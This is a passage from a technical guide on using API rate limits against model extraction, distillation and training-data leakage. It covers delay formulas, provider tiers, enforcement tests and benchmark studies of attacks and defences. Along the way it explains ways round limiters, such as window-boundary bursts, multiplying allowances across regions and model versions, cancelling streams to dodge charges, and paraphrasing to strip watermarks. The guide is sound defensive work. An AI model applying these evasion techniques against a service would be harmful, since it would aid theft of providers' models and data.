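| 60 a minute | 100 | 1.5 days |

Where several caps apply, the designer should calculate the time under each one and take the longest.

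The formula can also be solved for the rate limit, r = Q / (TA). A provider that wants at least 30 days to notice the attack can allow 296 queries a minute if the attacker uses one account. If it expects the attacker to use 100 accounts, it can allow each of them only 3 a minute, which would be useless to most developers.

The delay a rate limit imposes on an attacker helps only if the provider uses that time to detect the attack. OWASP says that exceeding the limit must create a log entry and, where appropriate, start an incident investigation. But a careful attacker stays just below the limit, so the provider also has to look at accounts that run close to their limit for days.

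### What the attacker pays

With c as the price of one query and a as the price of one account, the attack costs

C = Qc + Aa.

An attacker who wants to finish within T minutes needs A = Q / (rT) accounts, which gives

C = Q × (c + a / (rT)).

Suppose an account costs $10, a made-up figure, and the attacker wants to send 12.8 million queries within a day. With a limit of 60 queries a minute per account, the attacker needs 149 accounts, which cost $1,490. With a limit of 3,000, the attacker needs three, which cost $30. The queries cost about $4 for ada, so the accounts make up most of the cost in both cases.

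In distillation, by contrast, the output costs far more than the accounts. One million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $100,000 at GPT-6 Astra's output price. To collect them within a day at 60 requests a minute, the attacker would need 12 accounts, which would add $120. Making accounts harder to get would therefore deter hardly anyone who can afford to distil an expensive model, though it would deter someone attacking a cheap model through short queries.

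The account price and the limit appear only as a / (rT), so multiplying the price by ten burdens the attacker exactly as much as dividing the limit by ten. Raising the price is usually the better option, because honest customers open an account once but a low limit affects them every day. OWASP lists multifactor authentication, CAPTCHAs and identity checks among the ways to raise the price.

### Room for legitimate customers

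OWASP recommends basing limits on usage data or on the expected workload, and DataRobot suggests watching traffic for a week before adding reservations. A week could miss a large job that a customer runs at the end of each month, so a longer record is safer. If a limit is already in place, the record also needs to include rejected requests, because accepted requests never show demand above the limit.

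Average usage is a poor guide to setting a limit, because a few customers usually account for most of the traffic. Suppose a service has 10,000 customers. Half never exceed 2 requests a minute, 95% never exceed 60, and 99% never exceed 600. A cap of 60 requests a minute would restrict only 500 customers, but they probably bring in much of the revenue.

Legitimate high-volume customers are hard to tell from people who are collecting a model's outputs to train a copy of it. A shop that translates its whole catalogue, a research group that runs thousands of exam questions and a firm that labels a million support tickets all send large numbers of varied requests from a script, often through the night, as an extractor would. A provider can use volume to decide which accounts to review, but needs other evidence to decide which of them to block.

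A low default limit with exceptions works better here than one limit for everybody. The provider would keep the cap of 60 and ask the 500 large customers who they are and what they are building before raising theirs. Some will resent the questions, and an extractor can invent a plausible product, but the provider has to review only one customer in 20.

Limiting bursts and totals separately also helps. Many honest customers need a high rate for a few minutes and little for the rest of the day, whereas an extractor wants the highest rate around the clock. At 600 requests a minute, the 12.8 million queries take about 15 days. If the provider adds a quota of 10,000 requests a day, the same queries take 1,280 days, and a customer can still send 600 requests a minute for more than 16 minutes.

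### What providers publish

The table gives OpenAI's limits for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 5.5. Google shows customers their limits for each model in its AI Studio console.

| Tier | How customers qualify | Requests a minute | Tokens a minute | Monthly cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Build | $5 of purchases | 5,000 | 1 million | $500 |
| OpenAI Launch | $100 of purchases | 10,000 | 4 million | $5,000 |
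| OpenAI Grow | $500 of purchases | 15,000 | 40 million | $200,000 |
| Anthropic Start | Usage history and account standing | 4,000 | 2 million in, 400,000 out | $500 |
| Anthropic Build | Same | 10,000 | 5 million in, 1 million out | $1,000 |
| Anthropic Scale | Same | 13,000 | 10 million in, 2 million out | $200,000 |
| Google Tier 1 | A billing account | In AI Studio | In AI Studio | $250 |
| Google Tier 2 | $100 paid, and 3 days since the first payment | In AI Studio | In AI Studio | $2,000 |
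| Google Tier 3 | $1,000 paid, and 30 days since the first payment | In AI Studio | In AI Studio | $20,000 to $100,000 or more |

These per-minute limits are far too high to delay extraction much. The request limit on OpenAI's lowest paid tier would allow a customer to send 12.8 million requests in under two days.

On OpenAI's Build tier, the monthly spending cap would slow the distillation example more than the request or token limits. The request limit would delay it by 3.3 hours and the token limit by 33 hours, but spending the required $100,000 at $500 a month would take 200 months. That protection disappears when the customer moves up a tier, because OpenAI now raises the monthly cap to $200,000 after $500 of purchases, half of what its previous tiers required, and lists no waiting period. The Grow tier's published request and token limits would allow the same million answers in little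 more than an hour.

Purchases and heavy use are weak evidence of good faith, because an extractor also pays and uses the API heavily. According to Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API*, customers can request higher limits once they use at least half of their current ones, a condition that any extractor meets. Google's waiting periods are harder to get around, though an attacker can open accounts a month in advance. Anthropic may also start new organisations on an "Evaluation tier", whose lower limits rise as the account builds a history. It describes this as part of its protection against fraud and abuse.

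Raising each new account's limit gradually can reduce the advantage of having many accounts. Suppose each new account may send 1,000 queries a day and the allowance doubles every 30 days. One account would need about 260 days to send 12.8 million queries. A group of 100 accounts would need about ten weeks, compared with a day and a half if each could send a constant 60 queries a minute. The schedule would also hurt a start-up whose product becomes popular in its first week, so it needs a faster route for customers who verify their identity.

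Under OpenAI's "ramp-rate limit", customers sending more than roughly 1 million input tokens a minute should not increase their traffic by more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, going from 1 million to 40 million tokens a minute takes about two and a half hours. This gives the servers time to adapt but would barely delay an extractor.

### What the guidance recommends

OWASP gives the most detailed advice, most of which is covered above. It also allows exceptions where a limit could block something urgent, such as emergency dispatch or real-time fraud detection.

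MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and defences against them, recommends that operators "limit the total number and rate of queries a user can perform", according to the copy kept by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre. A service with only a per-minute limit follows half of this advice, because it doesn't cap the total. MITRE's *Excessive Queries* adds a reason for limits that is unrelated to extraction. An attacker can send floods of ordinary queries to run up the operator's bill and slow the service for everyone else.

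MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, which builds on ATLAS and on standards from the US agency NIST, advocates choosing security controls that match the level of risk. For query limits, that would mean setting a separate limit for each leak, based on the number of queries the attack needs.

### Leaks that need only a few queries

The delay formula also shows where a limit is useless. The times below are for one account.

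| Queries needed | At 1 a minute | At 60 a minute | At 5,000 a minute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |
| 100 | 1.7 hours | 1.7 minutes | 1.2 seconds |
| 10,000 | 7 days | 2.8 hours | 2 minutes |
| 12.8 million | 24 years | 148 days | 1.8 days |

Most cross-user leaks belong in the first row, as do leaks of a reasoning trace or a developer's hidden instructions. Rate limits cannot stop these leaks, however low they are set.

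Membership inference (finding out whether a particular record was in the training data) can also take a single query if the attacker already has the record. OWASP's estimate puts extracting sensitive training data near the second row. Even a limit of one request a minute, too slow for almost any product, would delay extraction by only a few hours.

Some attacks can be prepared without querying the protected model. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops a harmful input on a similar model of their own, where no limit applies, and then uses it on the protected one.

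## Testing whether a rate limit is enforced

A rate limiter set to 60 requests a minute can admit 120 requests within two seconds and still be working as designed. Testers therefore need to know how the limiter counts requests before they can tell correct behaviour from a fault. They should run these tests only on their own system or with permission, because bursts can slow the service for other customers.

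### How limiters count

The simplest method is the fixed window, a counter that resets at the start of every minute. A customer who sends 60 requests at 12:00:59 and another 60 at 12:01:00 stays within the limit in both minutes. Appwrite, which makes server software for apps, points out that a fixed window also unblocks all customers at the same instant, so their retries tend to arrive together.

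A request log prevents the double burst by storing the time of every request and counting those in the last 60 seconds. It is exact but needs a lot of memory and processing, as Desgats, in *How we built rate limiting capable of scaling to millions of domains*, explains. The network company Cloudflare chose a sliding-window counter instead, which stores only two numbers per customer:

estimate = previous minute's count × share of that minute still in the window + current minute's count

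In Desgats' example, the limit is 50 requests a minute. A customer sent 42 requests in the previous minute and has sent 18 in the first 15 seconds of the current minute. The estimate is 42 × 0.75 + 18 = 49.5, so one more request would exceed the limit.

The formula assumes that the previous minute's requests arrived evenly. Cloudflare analysed 400 million requests and found that the formula wrongly admitted or refused only 0.003% of them. But with a limit of 60 requests a minute, someone who knows the formula can send 60 in the last second of one minute and then about one a second as the estimate falls, for a total of about 119 within 60 seconds.

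A token bucket holds up to a fixed number of tokens (here request permits, not pieces of text). Each request takes one, and the bucket refills at a steady rate. In t seconds it admits at most b + rt requests, where b is the bucket's size and r is the number of tokens added per second. A full bucket of 60 that refills at one token a second can therefore admit about 120 requests in the first minute and 60 a minute after that.

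| Method, at 60 a minute | Most in 2 seconds | Most in 60 seconds | Most in an hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed window | 120 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Request log | 60 | 60 | 3,600 |
| Sliding-window counter | About 61 | About 119 | About 3,660 |
| Token bucket of 60 | 62 | 120 | 3,660 |
| Token bucket of 1 | 3 | 61 | 3,601 |

Anthropic uses a token bucket and warns that it may enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute as one a second. A tester who sent 60 requests at once could then get 59 refusals from a limiter that works correctly. Microsoft typically checks the request rate on its Azure OpenAI service over 1 or 10 seconds. If it checks every second, a limit of 600 a minute makes the eleventh request in any second fail. Cloudflare lets customers of its AI gateway choose between fixed and sliding windows (*Rate limiting*), so the correct result can differ between two users of the same product.

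These differences hardly matter to someone copying a model, because over an hour the most generous method admits only 1.7% more requests than the request log. Separate counters on several servers have a much larger effect, because they multiply the rate for as long as the attack lasts. Envoy Gateway's *Rate Limiting* gives the example of two servers that each allow 50 requests a minute and so may admit up to 100 in total. Five servers that each allow 60 a minute would admit 300, shortening the attack of 12.8 million queries from 148 days to 30. If each server also used a fixed window, a customer could get 600 requests through in two seconds.

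### What a single refusal proves

*Rate Limiting*, a test published by the AI evaluation company LatticeFlow, sends a burst of requests above the declared limit. The service scores 1.0 if it rejects at least one of them and 0 otherwise.

This is a reasonable first check, because a service without any limiter will usually fail it. But LatticeFlow's scoring guide takes a single refusal to mean that "unbounded consumption is prevented", which doesn't follow. The five servers above would pass by admitting 300 of a tester's 400 requests and refusing 100, but a service that admitted 399 would also pass.

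The refusal may come from a limit other than the one under test. For example, a customer that exceeds OpenAI's ramp-rate limit gets error 429 with the code "slow_down". A correct limiter can also fail the test. It should admit all 61 requests in a burst if they straddle the boundary of a fixed window, or if they take two seconds to reach a token bucket that holds 60.

LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, publishes a test that counts how many requests get through. Two copies of the gateway forward requests to two model deployments, each with a limit of 100 requests a minute. The tester sends 600 requests a minute and expects 200 to succeed. The test is meant to reveal whether each copy of the gateway keeps its own count, which could let up to 400 through.

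The mock model in LiteLLM's instructions has its own limit of 100 requests a minute. With two mock models, about 200 requests a minute would succeed even if the gateway enforced no limit. The tester should remove the mock models' limit and count how many requests reach them.

### The test sequence

The expected results below are for an organisation with a limit of 60 requests a minute, enforced by a token bucket that holds 60 tokens and refills at one a second. Every test starts with a full bucket.

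| Test | Expected result | Fault if the result differs | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55 a minute for 20 minutes | All succeed | The limiter checks shorter periods or counts requests twice | Enlarge the bucket, or publish the short-term limit |
| 66 a minute for 20 minutes | All succeed for 10 minutes, then 60 a minute | The limit is missing or too loose | Correct the configured rate |
| 400 at once | About 60 succeed | Each server keeps its own count (300 succeed if there are five) | Share one counter |
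| 60 just before a new minute and 60 just after | About 62 succeed | The limiter uses a fixed window (120 succeed) | Change the method, or document the burst |
| 59 requests, then 50 at the same instant | 1 or 2 of the 50 succeed | Requests race the counter | Check and update the count in one step |
| 60 at once from each of three regions | About 60 succeed in total | Each region keeps its own count | Share the count, or divide the allowance |
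| 60 at once from each of two keys | About 60 succeed in total | The limit applies to keys, not the organisation | Count by organisation |
| 60 at once through each route to the model | About 60 in total, or the documented sum | Some route has no counter or a separate one | Count where all routes meet |
| 30 failed and 30 cancelled requests, then 60 normal ones | As documented: few normal ones succeed if all count, about 30 if failures don't | The service refunds work it has done, or charges for requests it never ran | Charge for actual use |
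| 400 at once while the counter store is down | The fallback the operator chose | The service admits everything, or nothing | Set a local cap on each server |
| A second tenant sends 55 a minute while the first floods the service | All the second tenant's requests succeed | Tenants share a counter or a queue | Separate the counters, reserve capacity |

The second row shows why the length of a test matters. At 66 requests a minute, the bucket loses only six permits a minute, so it takes ten minutes to empty. Someone who tested for only five minutes would see no refusals and wrongly conclude that the service had no limit.

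For the boundary test, the tester should record times at the server, because network delays can move a request into the next minute. A tester without server access can use the response headers of services such as OpenAI's, which give the remaining allowance and the time until it resets. Longer limits also have boundaries. Google resets its daily request quotas at midnight Pacific time, so a customer could use one day's quota just before midnight and the next day's just after, as fast as the per-minute limits allow.

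### Counters that several servers use

A race occurs when a limiter reads the count, decides whether to allow the request, and writes the new count in separate steps. Theory Delta's *Your LLM gateway will silently overspend your budget and bypass your guardrails* (2026) summarises a bug report about LiteLLM in which five simultaneous requests used 663 tokens against a limit of 100 a minute. The limiter had read a count of zero for all five requests before updating it for any of them.

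The requests averaged about 133 tokens each, so if they were of similar length, even one would have exceeded the limit. Without the race, the limiter would have admitted the first request and refused the other four. The race therefore caused most of the excess, and the rest arose because the limiter did not check the first request's size. Theory Delta adds that a low-traffic test environment would not reveal the problem, so the test needs to send its requests simultaneously.

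The fix is to make the check and the update one atomic operation, so that no other request can act between them. Cloudflare rejected the leaky bucket, a close relative of the token bucket, partly because its data store couldn't perform the necessary steps atomically. Cloudflare also updates its counts in the background to avoid slowing down requests, so a fast burst can get through before the servers start blocking.

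Sharing one count across the world takes time, so Cloudflare keeps a separate count in each data centre. This works because it limits requests by network address, and requests from one address normally reach the same data centre. An AI provider that limits organisations can't rely on this, because one organisation may send requests from several regions. The provider could enforce a limit of 60 requests a minute by allowing 20 in each of three regions, but a customer that uses only one region would then get a third of what it paid for.

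If the shared counter fails, caps on individual servers can still limit the damage. Envoy's *Global rate limiting* describes a two-stage design, in which a local token bucket absorbs large bursts before a shared limit applies finer control. The design is meant to reduce load on the shared service, but Envoy Gateway's local limits don't depend on any external service, so they should keep working during an outage. A local cap of 30 a minute on each of five servers would admit at most 150 a minute in steady use, which is 2.5 times the intended limit but much better than no limit. The tester should also check whether the counts return to zero when the store restarts, giving customers a second full allowance.

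### Every route to the same model

A tester should load-test each route to the model separately, then all of them together. These routes include ordinary and streamed answers, batch jobs, older model versions, the provider's web application and any cloud company that resells the model.

Some routes have separate allowances by design. According to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle endpoint*, two addresses for the same model on Amazon Bedrock have independent quotas, and one has no cap on requests. Anthropic's "fast mode" for certain Opus models also has its own limits. Google caps priority requests at 0.3 times the standard limit but also counts them toward the overall limit, so using both routes should give no extra allowance. These differences are not enforcement faults if the totals match the documentation.

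Undocumented gaps are more serious. Theory Delta reports that LiteLLM did not track budgets on its pass-through routes, which forward requests in the provider's own format. A tester also needs to know who sets the limits on a resold model. AWS explains that Anthropic directly manages the limits for Claude Platform on AWS, so the AWS quota system is the wrong place to look up the expected result.

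### Limits on tokens

A service can count the tokens in a prompt when it arrives, but it can't tell how long the answer will be. Many services therefore reserve tokens at the start and correct the count afterwards. Microsoft's *Foundation Model APIs limits and quotas*, which covers models from Databricks on Azure, gives the example of a request that allows up to 500 output tokens. The service reserves 500, the model writes 350, and the service returns 150 to the customer's allowance.

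The request setting max_tokens, which caps the length of the answer, usually determines the reservation. The examples in AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock* show that the reservation can be too large or too small. Each request has 4,000 input tokens that count toward the quota and produces 1,000 output tokens, each of which counts as five:

| max_tokens | Reserved at the start | Charged at the end |
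| --- | --- | --- |
| 32,000 | 36,000 | 9,000 |
| 1,250 | 5,250 | 9,000 |

AWS recommends the lower setting because it lets customers run more requests at once. But AWS counts each output token once when it reserves quota and five times when it deducts the final usage, so the limiter can admit requests that together exceed the quota. With a quota of 52,500 tokens, ten simultaneous requests could reserve the whole quota and then use 90,000, or 1.7 times the limit. AWS adjusts the count while the model generates output, which can block later requests but not the ten already admitted. Multiplying max_tokens by five in the reservation would prevent the excess.

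When the customer doesn't set max_tokens, the service uses a default. According to an AWS guide to monitoring quotas, Bedrock then reserves 64,000 output tokens for Claude Sonnet, even if the answer takes only 100. A customer with 200,000 tokens a minute could start only three such requests at once. LiteLLM's *[Beta] Separate ITPM / OTPM Rate Limits* describes a compromise that reserves at most a quarter of the output limit. With a limit of 100,000, four requests can run at once, each with 25,000 tokens reserved. If the model can write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, those four could produce about 131,000. LiteLLM's documentation says that long answers can exceed the limit in this way.

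Anthropic counts output tokens as the model produces them instead of reserving them in advance. It ignores max_tokens, so it doesn't refuse customers over text the model never writes. However, 200 simultaneous answers at 50 tokens a second each produce 600,000 tokens a minute, which exceeds the limit of 400,000 for Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's lowest standard tier. A tester needs to find out whether such a service interrupts answers in progress or only refuses new requests. AWS interrupts them on its bedrock-mantle route. This enforces the limit but leaves customers with incomplete answers.

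The tester also needs the provider's formula for counting tokens against the limit. A 1,000-token prompt with max_tokens set to 1,000 counts as about 1,000 tokens on OpenAI, which uses the larger of the two numbers, and about 2,000 on Azure, which adds them. Both providers estimate tokens from the number of characters, so small differences from the exact count are normal.

Cancelled requests need a separate test. If a service refunds the full reservation whenever a request ends early, a customer can stream almost the whole answer, cancel before the last few words and keep the text without using any allowance. The service should count every token the model produced against the customer's allowance. Retries create a similar risk. LiteLLM refunds the reservation once for each failed attempt, and a bug that refunded it twice would give the customer extra allowance.

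A long answer can also start in one minute and finish in the next. If it uses more tokens than were reserved for it, LiteLLM counts the excess in the minute when the answer finishes. Testers should therefore compare token totals over at least ten minutes, because the count for a single minute could look too high or too low even when the total is correct.

### When one tenant's load affects another

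In an example from Anthropic that works well as a test, an organisation may use 40,000 input tokens a minute and limits one of its workspaces to 30,000. The tester loads that workspace far beyond its limit while a second workspace sends 10,000 tokens a minute, all of which should succeed. Without the workspace limit, the first workspace could use up the whole 40,000. An administrator can confirm the configured limits beforehand through Anthropic's *Rate Limits API*.

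Separate counters are not enough to isolate organisations from each other, because customers still share processors. Microsoft says it may temporarily lower a customer's effective limit, typically for a few hours, when demand approaches the capacity of the shared pool. Šimůnek reported 19,000 refusals on Azure while using about 18,000 tokens a minute, 0.6% of his 3 million limit (*Rate limited even though we didnt have high traffic*, 2026). The error message attributed the refusals to high demand, though his post doesn't establish whose demand it was.

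A tester should measure the second tenant's success rate and response times with and without the first tenant's load, and record the reason for each refusal. On Azure, if the response headers show a lower limit than the configuration does, the limit has been temporarily reduced. The Databricks error message names the limit the customer exceeded. At Anthropic, a 429 without a "retry-after" header may mean that the organisation has reached its monthly spending cap, in which case the test is no longer measuring the rate limiter.

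### The measure to report

The main result is the ratio of admitted to permitted use, calculated for each route and identity:

admission ratio = use the service admitted / use the specification permits

For the token bucket above, the specification permits 3,660 requests in the first hour. The tester should also report the share of legitimate requests that the service refused, measured in a separate run just below the limit, because a service that refuses nearly everyone could still have an excellent admission ratio.

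In this invented example, the tester sends as many requests as possible for an hour and then sends 55 a minute for another hour. Both model versions are supposed to share one limit.

| Route and identity | Permitted | Admitted | Admission ratio | Wrongly refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One key, one region | 3,660 | 3,655 | 1.00 | 0 of 3,300 |
| Two keys of one organisation | 3,660 | 3,658 | 1.00 | 0 of 3,300 |
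| Streamed answers | 3,660 | 3,650 | 1.00 | 66 of 3,300 (2%) |
| Three regions | 3,660 | 10,970 | 3.00 | 0 of 3,300 |
| Current and older model versions | 3,660 | 7,315 | 2.00 | 0 of 3,300 |
| Both versions from three regions | 3,660 | 21,940 | 5.99 | 0 of 3,300 |

LatticeFlow's test would give every row a full score, because the service refused some requests in each case. Faults can also multiply, as in the last row, where the service keeps a separate count for each combination of region and model version. The customer therefore gets six allowances instead of one, and the 12.8 million queries would take 25 days instead of 148. An estimate of how long an attack takes should use the highest combined rate the tester achieved across all routes, since an attacker can combine them too.

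## Measuring what can be extracted within the limit

An effectiveness test measures what an attacker can learn by querying the service at the rate it actually allows. The provider attacks its own model with known methods, stops at the number of queries one account could send in a day, a month or a year, and plots the attacker's gain against the number of queries sent.

### Turning the limit into a budget

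The request budget should be based on the highest combined rate measured in the enforcement test. A correctly enforced limit of 60 requests a minute allows 86,400 a day, about 2.6 million in 30 days and 31.5 million a year. If separate counters give an account six allowances, as in the earlier example, the daily budget rises to about 518,000 requests.

Other caps can shrink the query budget. OpenAI's $500 monthly spending cap, for example, covers only 5,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each from GPT-6 Astra. An attack that needs one token per answer costs far less, so the request limit sets its budget instead. The tester has to calculate the query budget separately for each attack. Some results should also be plotted against tokens. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis et al., 2026) infers details of models' architecture and measures how the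 accuracy of those inferences changes with the token budget.

To avoid waiting a month, the tester can run the attacks against an internal copy of the service while a script counts the queries, as long as the copy returns the same fields and applies the same filters as the public API. If a year's budget of queries is too expensive to generate in full, the tester can train copies of the model at 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 queries and plot the results. If the curve is still rising at the last point, the tester can't tell from it how much an attacker could extract in a year.

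### Three measures and a control

The student is the model trained by distillation, and it is usually smaller than the original. The first measure is agreement, the share of new prompts on which the student and the original give the same answer. Two good free-text answers rarely match word for word, so testers compare them using a similarity score such as BERTScore. The second measure is the student's score on questions with known answers, compared with its score before training. The third, for training data extraction, is the share of protected text that the attacker recovers.

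None of these numbers means much without a control. Mindgard's *Model Leeching* (2025) describes an older attack that used about $50 of queries to ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo to train a small model to answer reading-comprehension questions. The small model gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT 73% of the time and a correct answer 75% of the time. But the questions came from SQuAD, a public data set that includes human-written answers, so the attacker could have trained the small model on those answers without querying ChatGPT.

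The control student starts from the same model and trains on as many examples as the copy, but all of them come from freely available data. The leak is the part of the improvement that the control doesn't reach:

share of gap closed = (copy's score − control's score) / (original's score − control's score)

If the original scores 80%, the copy 70% and the control 65%, the copy has closed a third of the gap between the control and the original. Comparing the copy with the untrained student instead would count ordinary learning as extraction.

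Tests of how often a student model agrees with the original also need a comparison with models that were not trained on the original's answers. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put 508 multiple-choice questions to a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, three students trained on its answers and several comparison models that were not. The students chose the same option as the original on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions. Two of the comparison models agreed with it more often than any student did: a small Qwen model on 71% and an older Qwen model on 55%. Both come from the same company as the original, which may explain some of the similarity.

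Even a copy that doesn't perform well can be useful for transfer attacks. Mindgard reports that developing attacks on its student model raised their success against the original by 11%. A provider worried about such attacks should measure how well they transfer, because the copy's accuracy and its agreement with the original don't show this.

### Six attacks and ten defences

The same study, from October 2026, benchmarks six extraction attacks and ten defences. It assumes an API that returns only text. The comparison of attacks used Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters as the original and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion as the student. Most of the queries were real user prompts, mixed with questions from public tests.

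Four of the attacks each ran with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries. SeqKD trains the student model directly on the original model's answers. SODA adds a second stage that teaches the student to prefer those answers to its own. Model Leeching discards the explanation and keeps the final answer. QEDKS starts with three questions and generates the rest from templates and by following up on earlier answers.

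| Attack | Accuracy, 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 10,000 queries | Similarity to the original, 100 queries | 10,000 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SeqKD | 60.7% | 61.1% | 60.5% | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| SODA | 60.9% | 61.1% | 61.4% | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Model Leeching | 61.7% | 61.1% | 56.3% | 0.34 | −0.01 |
| QEDKS | 59.9% | 59.1% | 57.7% | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Using a hundred times as many queries barely improved the student model's accuracy, and the results for Model Leeching and QEDKS got worse. The student was a finished chat model that could already answer many of these questions, and the benchmark doesn't report its accuracy before the attack. It may have scored about 61% to begin with, in which case the attacks didn't improve it. The flat curves therefore don't establish that a rate limit in this range makes no difference. The two remaining attacks, LoRD and GAD, use more elaborate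 training and scored lower at 1,000 queries (57.4% and 55.8%).

To test the defences, Liu, Zhao and colleagues used the large Qwen model as the original, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student, and 1,000 queries per attack. Three defences alter the answers to make them less useful for training. The table shows the change in the student's accuracy, in percentage points.

| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
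| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADS | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only one of the nine changes is larger than about a point, and the smaller ones could be due to chance. ADS worked against QEDKS but not against the other two, so a provider that tested ADS only against QEDKS would have overrated it.

The other seven defences try to detect extraction instead of preventing it. Two of three traffic detectors flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, but none caught more than 5% of the SeqKD batches, whose prompts looked like ordinary use. The false-alarm rates come from only four batches of harmless traffic, so a detector that raised no false alarms on them could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 53%.

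Three more defences hide a statistical signal in the answers so that the provider can later look for it in a suspected copy. The signals rarely survived training. One method, Radioactivity, gave almost the same p-value, about 3 × 10⁻⁸, for a QEDKS student trained on answers with the signal and for one trained on answers without it, so even a p-value this low can't be taken as proof of copying. The last defence, DuFFin, used the 508 questions above to identify copies. It ranked a copy above an unrelated model in only two of 12 pairs, which is worse than guessing.

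Liu, Zhao and colleagues also tested attackers who rewrite the answers before training to remove any hidden signal. Translating the answers into French and back lowered the student's accuracy by 5 to 11 points compared with training on the protected answers, while paraphrasing lowered it by at most 4 points. This loss of accuracy is a real drawback for the attacker, though in these tests there was little signal to remove.

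### A clone from fewer than 10,000 queries

*Clone What You Can't Steal* (Gharami, Aluvihare and colleagues, 2025) reports copying a model with fewer than 10,000 queries while avoiding "API rate-limit defenses". The attack first recovered the last layer from leaked logits, much as in the 2024 attack, and then trained a student model on a public data set to replace the other layers. The student reproduced 97.6% of the original's "hidden-state geometry", a measure of how similarly the two models represent text internally. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was 7.3% higher than the original's. The whole attack took less than 24 hours of processor time.

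The claim about rate limits is plausible given so few queries, but the original model had only six layers. Promptfoo's *LLM Security Database* identifies it as distilGPT-2, an open model with about 82 million parameters, and lists no independent reproduction of the result.

The attack also needs far more data per response than current commercial APIs return. The last layer of distilGPT-2 has about 50,000 rows and 768 columns, or 38.6 million numbers. With 20 logprobs per response, 10,000 queries yield at most 200,000 values, which is too few to determine the layer. Each response would have to contain several thousand logits. The result is a good reason not to return full logits, but weak evidence that anyone could clone a commercial model within its rate limit. Much of the student's ability may also have come from the public data. Training a control student without the stolen layer would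 test this.

### Measuring the risk to training data

For training data, the provider can calculate how many queries an attack needs without running it. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) defines a property called (l, b)-inextractability. An API has this property for a set of protected texts if an attacker needs at least 2ᵇ queries, on average, to make it produce any passage of l tokens from them. A passage with b = 0 comes out on the first query, one with b = 10 takes about 1,000 queries, and each increase of 1 in b doubles the number.

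The provider estimates b from the model's own predictions:

1. Run the model once over the protected text. At each position, rank all tokens by how likely the model considers them, given the text so far, and note the rank r of the true next token.
2. Assume an attacker who can choose the best sampling settings for every token. Restricting the choice to the top r tokens and making them equally likely gives the true token a probability of 1/r.
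3. Multiply these probabilities over the l tokens of the passage to get p, the chance of producing it in one try.
4. Take b = −log₂ p for the passage that is easiest to extract.

Suppose that in a passage of 50 tokens the true token ranks first 45 times and second 5 times. Then p = (1/2)⁵ = 1/32 and b = 5. The chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 64% after 32 tries and 96% after 100.

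No real attacker could choose the settings this well, because that requires knowing the rank of each token in advance. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows the text before the passage. The estimate is therefore deliberately pessimistic, whereas an actual attack shows only the minimum that can be extracted. The estimate also takes little compute, because it needs only one pass over each document.

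The measure converts a rate limit into bits. The table assumes one account at 60 requests a minute.

| Period | Queries | Equivalent b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A day | 86,400 | 16.4 |
| 30 days | 2.6 million | 21.3 |
| A year | 31.5 million | 24.9 |

At 60 requests a minute, a user with one account could expect to extract a passage with b below 21.3 bits within a month. Cutting the limit to 1 request a minute lowers that threshold by only 5.9 bits, to 15.4. This protects passages between the two values, but not those near zero.

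An attacker who will accept any protected passage has an easier task than one who wants a specific passage. If the set contains a million passages and each has a b of 32, the chance that a query produces one of them could be a million times higher than for a single passage. The attacker might need only about 4,300 queries instead of 4.3 billion. A provider that protects a large collection should use this lower figure when it sets a limit.

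Liu, Evans and Xiong write that capping the number of token probabilities an API returns is a "natural defense" if the provider can attribute queries to individuals. However, that condition and the graph they cite fit a cap on the number of attempts instead. In the graph, when the model samples from its 40 most likely tokens, the share of extractable passages grows with the number of attempts. It levels off at about 1.5%, even after 100,000 attempts per passage, because a passage that contains a token outside the top 40 can never appear. A provider can therefore also reduce the risk by fixing the sampling settings instead of letting customers choose them.

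Other defences were tested on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using text from books. At b = 32, 20% of the passages were extractable. Training the model to follow instructions and then to avoid reciting its training data reduced this to 0.4%, and adding API limits reduced it to 0.03%. However, 2³² queries would take one account 136 years at 60 a minute. For a provider with that limit, the share extractable below 21.3 bits is more relevant, and the risk and the improvement may be quite different there. The experiments also used open models with simulated restrictions, so they don't show how well a commercial API's limits work.

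Differential privacy, which adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, also reduced extraction. But strengthening its guarantee brought little further improvement, especially for short passages. The guarantee limits how well an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data (membership inference), which is a different risk from extraction. Liu, Evans and Xiong prove that a low risk of one doesn't guarantee a low risk of the other, so extraction has to be measured even if a model passes a membership-inference test.

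This test also needs a control. Some passages the model had never seen were easy to extract too, probably because form letters and stock phrases are predictable. The tester should run the same calculation on comparable text from outside the training set and report both shares. If an attack on the live model recovers real secrets, the tester also has to protect them. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) truncated and masked the API keys it recovered from commercial platforms and did not use any recovered secret to access other services.

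### Making each answer less useful

A provider can also reduce what each query reveals without changing the number of queries allowed. The simplest way is to return coarser scores, which has the same drawbacks for honest customers as restricting logprobs.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Caliber*, add random noise to the scores instead, but only for accounts that the provider has flagged as suspicious. The provider chooses how much accuracy the flagged account should keep, such as 75% of the normal level. The same amount of noise affects models differently, so Caliber measures it against S, the median gap between a model's two highest logits:

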